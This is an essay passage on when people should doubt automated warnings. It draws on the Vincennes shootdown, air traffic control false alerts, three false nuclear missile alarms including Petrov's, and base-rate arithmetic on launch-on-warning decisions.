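The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft accurately. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The ship's tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily and was at 13,500 feet when the missile hit.

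The tapes also show only a civilian identification code from the airliner. An operator had reported a military code, possibly because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield, where it could have picked up another aircraft.

Aegis raised no alarm during the Vincennes engagement, though many accounts group the incident with ignored alarms. The system could alert the crew to certain kinds of approaching aircraft or ships, but the *Formal Investigation* records that nothing met the conditions for an alert. The crew had correct data and misread or misreported it. Someone needed to check the spoken reports against the data on the screens, and more distrust of the machine would not have helped.

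It is uncertain whether the altitude error caused the passengers' deaths. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it by far the most puzzling mistake but thought it unlikely to have been decisive. An aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and the captain decided to fire within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent. The chairman was defending a fellow officer, however, and acknowledged that nobody could be sure how much the report had influenced the captain. He recommended that Aegis show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which suggests that the existing display made the mistake too easy.

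### Looking for a cry-wolf effect

Frequent false alarms may lead people to ignore true ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites research linking false alarms to slower and less frequent responses. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies with more mixed results. In some, drivers complied less with warnings that were often false, while in others the false-alarm rate made little difference.

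Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the effect in real operations by examining radar tracks around 497 alerts at five American facilities. Each alert warned a controller that two aircraft might come too close together. They checked whether the danger was real, whether an aircraft changed course, and how quickly.

Overall, 47 percent of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them later, which suggests that false alarms did not cause neglect. Aircraft did not come too close more often at these facilities either. Controllers were watching the traffic themselves and often dealt with a conflict before the alert appeared, so the alert was a second check on work they were already doing.

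This is good evidence that frequent false alarms do not always make professionals careless. But a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect, and more than half of the alerts were true, so controllers had good reason to keep checking them.

Controllers have less reason to check other alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings in American en-route centres were nuisances. The estimates relied partly on whether controllers responded, so some of the alerts counted as nuisances may have been true alerts that controllers ignored. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many alerts were very brief, so the lack of response doesn't prove neglect. *The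 Impacts of Systematic False Alarms*, a 2024 study of upper airspace in West Africa, argues that if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as other alarms, controllers may come to disregard the system's alerts in general.

Missile warning differs from the other cases because its operators may never see a true alarm for the kind of attack that matters most. They cannot learn from experience what such an attack looks like on their screens, or watch the sky themselves as a controller watches traffic.

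### Three false missile warnings

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and concluded within minutes that there was no attack. By then, the Air Force had launched fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

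On 3 June 1980, displays at American command posts again showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The number of missiles on the screens kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors had detected nothing. A faulty chip was corrupting the messages that NORAD sent to the other command posts. The same chip caused another false warning three days later.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Oko satellite system gave a false alarm of an American missile attack. By Stanislav Petrov's later account, it reported one missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable, and no radar had confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

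In all three years, people rightly rejected the warning, but not simply because it came from a machine. The American officers had other sensors to consult. Petrov had less information, and one of his reasons would not have applied if the fault had shown 500 missiles instead of five.

### One real alarm in 3,000

Because nuclear attacks are so rare, an officer who doubts a missile warning is very likely to be right. Suppose a warning system raises three false alarms a year, the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the system would detect any attack. Over 1,000 years, it would raise on average 3,000 false alarms and one real one, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 3,000 times out of 3,001. The same calculation gives the positive predictive value of drug alerts, though the danger here is much rarer.

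The officer's record would therefore be almost useless for predicting how well they would handle a real attack. In a 20-year career, the officer would see about 60 false alarms and have a 98 percent chance of never seeing a real one. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would probably finish with the same perfect record as someone with perfect judgment. The record would show only that the officer had not believed every alarm.

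The assumed numbers matter a great deal, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack.

| Situation | False alarms | Chance of attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 3 a year | 1 in 1,000 that year | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Ordinary year with a much better system | 3 a century | 1 in 1,000 that year | about 1 in 31 |
| Severe crisis | 3 a year | 1 in 100 that week | about 1 in 7 |

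Habitually doubting alarms is thus far less reliable in a crisis, when it matters most, than in an ordinary year. The better system's alarms would still nearly always be false, but they would come 33 years apart on average, so most officers would never have dealt with one. They would have seen only a system that was always right, which could encourage the deference that James Johnson expects in his work on nuclear command.

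Independent evidence allows an officer to doubt some alarms more than others. Suppose that, in the ordinary year, separate radars would confirm 95 percent of real attacks but only one in 1,000 false alarms. If the radars detect nothing, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 1 in 60,000. If they confirm it, the chance rises to about one in four. Most confirmed alarms would still be false, but dismissing one without further checks would be reckless.

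The second source must also be independent. In 1979, the same exercise data appeared on displays at several command posts, so an officer who telephoned another post would have heard about the same false attack. Officers found the mistake by checking the sensors. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data into one assessment might make this check harder, particularly if, as Shanahan warns, leaders did not know that AI had shaped the intelligence they were reading.

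### Whether disregard is a safeguard

Someone could find these false alarms and the high override rates in hospitals and courts reassuring. If people tend to reject advice from machines, a system that only advises should be unable to cause a disaster by itself.

The historical record is too short to support this. If people accepted half of all serious false warnings, they would still reject three in a row one time in eight. The three episodes are also not a random sample, because a false warning that led to nuclear war would have killed most of the people who could have recorded it.

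Officers would be a dependable safeguard only if they rejected almost every false alarm. With three false alarms a year, officers who rejected 99 percent of them would accept one about every 33 years. At 99.9 percent, they would accept one about every 333 years, still three times as often as a real attack would occur. The West Point cadets who classified aircraft followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time. Officers who accepted false alarms at that rate would accept one roughly every four years. However, the cadets were playing a quick game with little at stake, and others up the chain of command would still have to agree before missiles were launched. But they may all make the same mistake if they see the same false data.

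If officers dismissed every alarm, they would stop all false warnings at that point in the chain, but the state would be paying for satellites and radars whose reports could never change a decision. It would be safer to admit this and plan without them. The officers would also be unlikely to keep dismissing every alarm, since a new commander, a crisis or an apparently better machine could lead them to start trusting warnings again. They would then have had no practice at telling true warnings from false ones.

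The greater danger is that an organisation counts on a check it does not have. Airlines flying to Guam could reasonably but wrongly assume that controllers had a low-altitude warning. A government that says a human reviews every machine assessment may be equally mistaken if its officers approve everything or reject everything. Saltini and Pan's proposal to estimate the chance that each safeguard works would help if the estimates came from realistic tests with both true and false warnings. Johnson's *Foxes And Hedgehogs* raises another difficulty, because if leaders differ in how readily they question a machine, testing one leader is a poor guide to how the next will behave.

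Poor overrides can also lead organisations to take the decision away from people. The BFU's conclusion about TCAS effectively took it away from pilots, and Angelova and colleagues' finding that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm supports a similar argument in court. Anyone who defends human control over nuclear weapons on the grounds that people are ready to overrule machines therefore faces the objection that, if most overrides are bad, the machine should decide.

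That reply works for TCAS but not for nuclear launch, where obeying a false warning would do far more harm. A pilot who climbs unnecessarily can come back down. An officer who often ignored true warnings of attack would judge them poorly, but might still prevent a war that an automatic system would have started. Human control can be worth keeping even if people are less accurate than the machine, as long as they rarely make the worst mistake.

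### When doubt is the cheaper error

The best defence of excessive doubt therefore depends on the consequences of each error. If about one alarm in 3,000 is real, launching on a warning makes sense only if ignoring a real attack is at least 3,000 times as bad as launching because of a false one. Launching by mistake would kill enormous numbers of people and probably provoke a nuclear reply, so a ratio anywhere near that high seems implausible. Even in the crisis week, launching would make sense only if ignoring a real attack were at least about six times as bad.

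Launching would not stop the missiles already on their way, so a country suffers the attack whether or not it waits for proof. By waiting, it loses the chance to use weapons that the attack destroys. If it has submarines that would survive, it can still retaliate, which makes waiting much less damaging than it first appears.

Two objections have some merit. A country whose missiles and leaders could all be destroyed in one strike has much more to lose by waiting, and an enemy that believed officers would dismiss every warning might be more willing to attack. But both are stronger reasons to build forces that can survive a first strike than to act quickly on a warning that is probably false.

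The argument for doubting missile warnings applies only to irreversible actions. Officers who dismiss a warning entirely also miss the chance to check other sensors, wake their superiors or move leaders to safety, and these steps are worth taking even when the alarm is almost certainly false. Some precautions are themselves risky, since an enemy that saw bombers preparing to take off might think an attack was coming. Commanders therefore need to decide in advance which steps a doubtful warning justifies and which require proof.

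Doubting a machine is less helpful when wrongly firing and wrongly waiting are both irreversible. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a shot. The Navy then gave its commanders clearer authority to act before being fired on. Fourteen months later, the captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire on an aircraft that was flying towards the ship and not answering. He fired, killing 290 civilians, but waiting could have led to the deaths of his crew. A general rule to doubt the machine would not have helped him decide, because the machine's data, read correctly, was some of the best evidence that the aircraft was not attacking.
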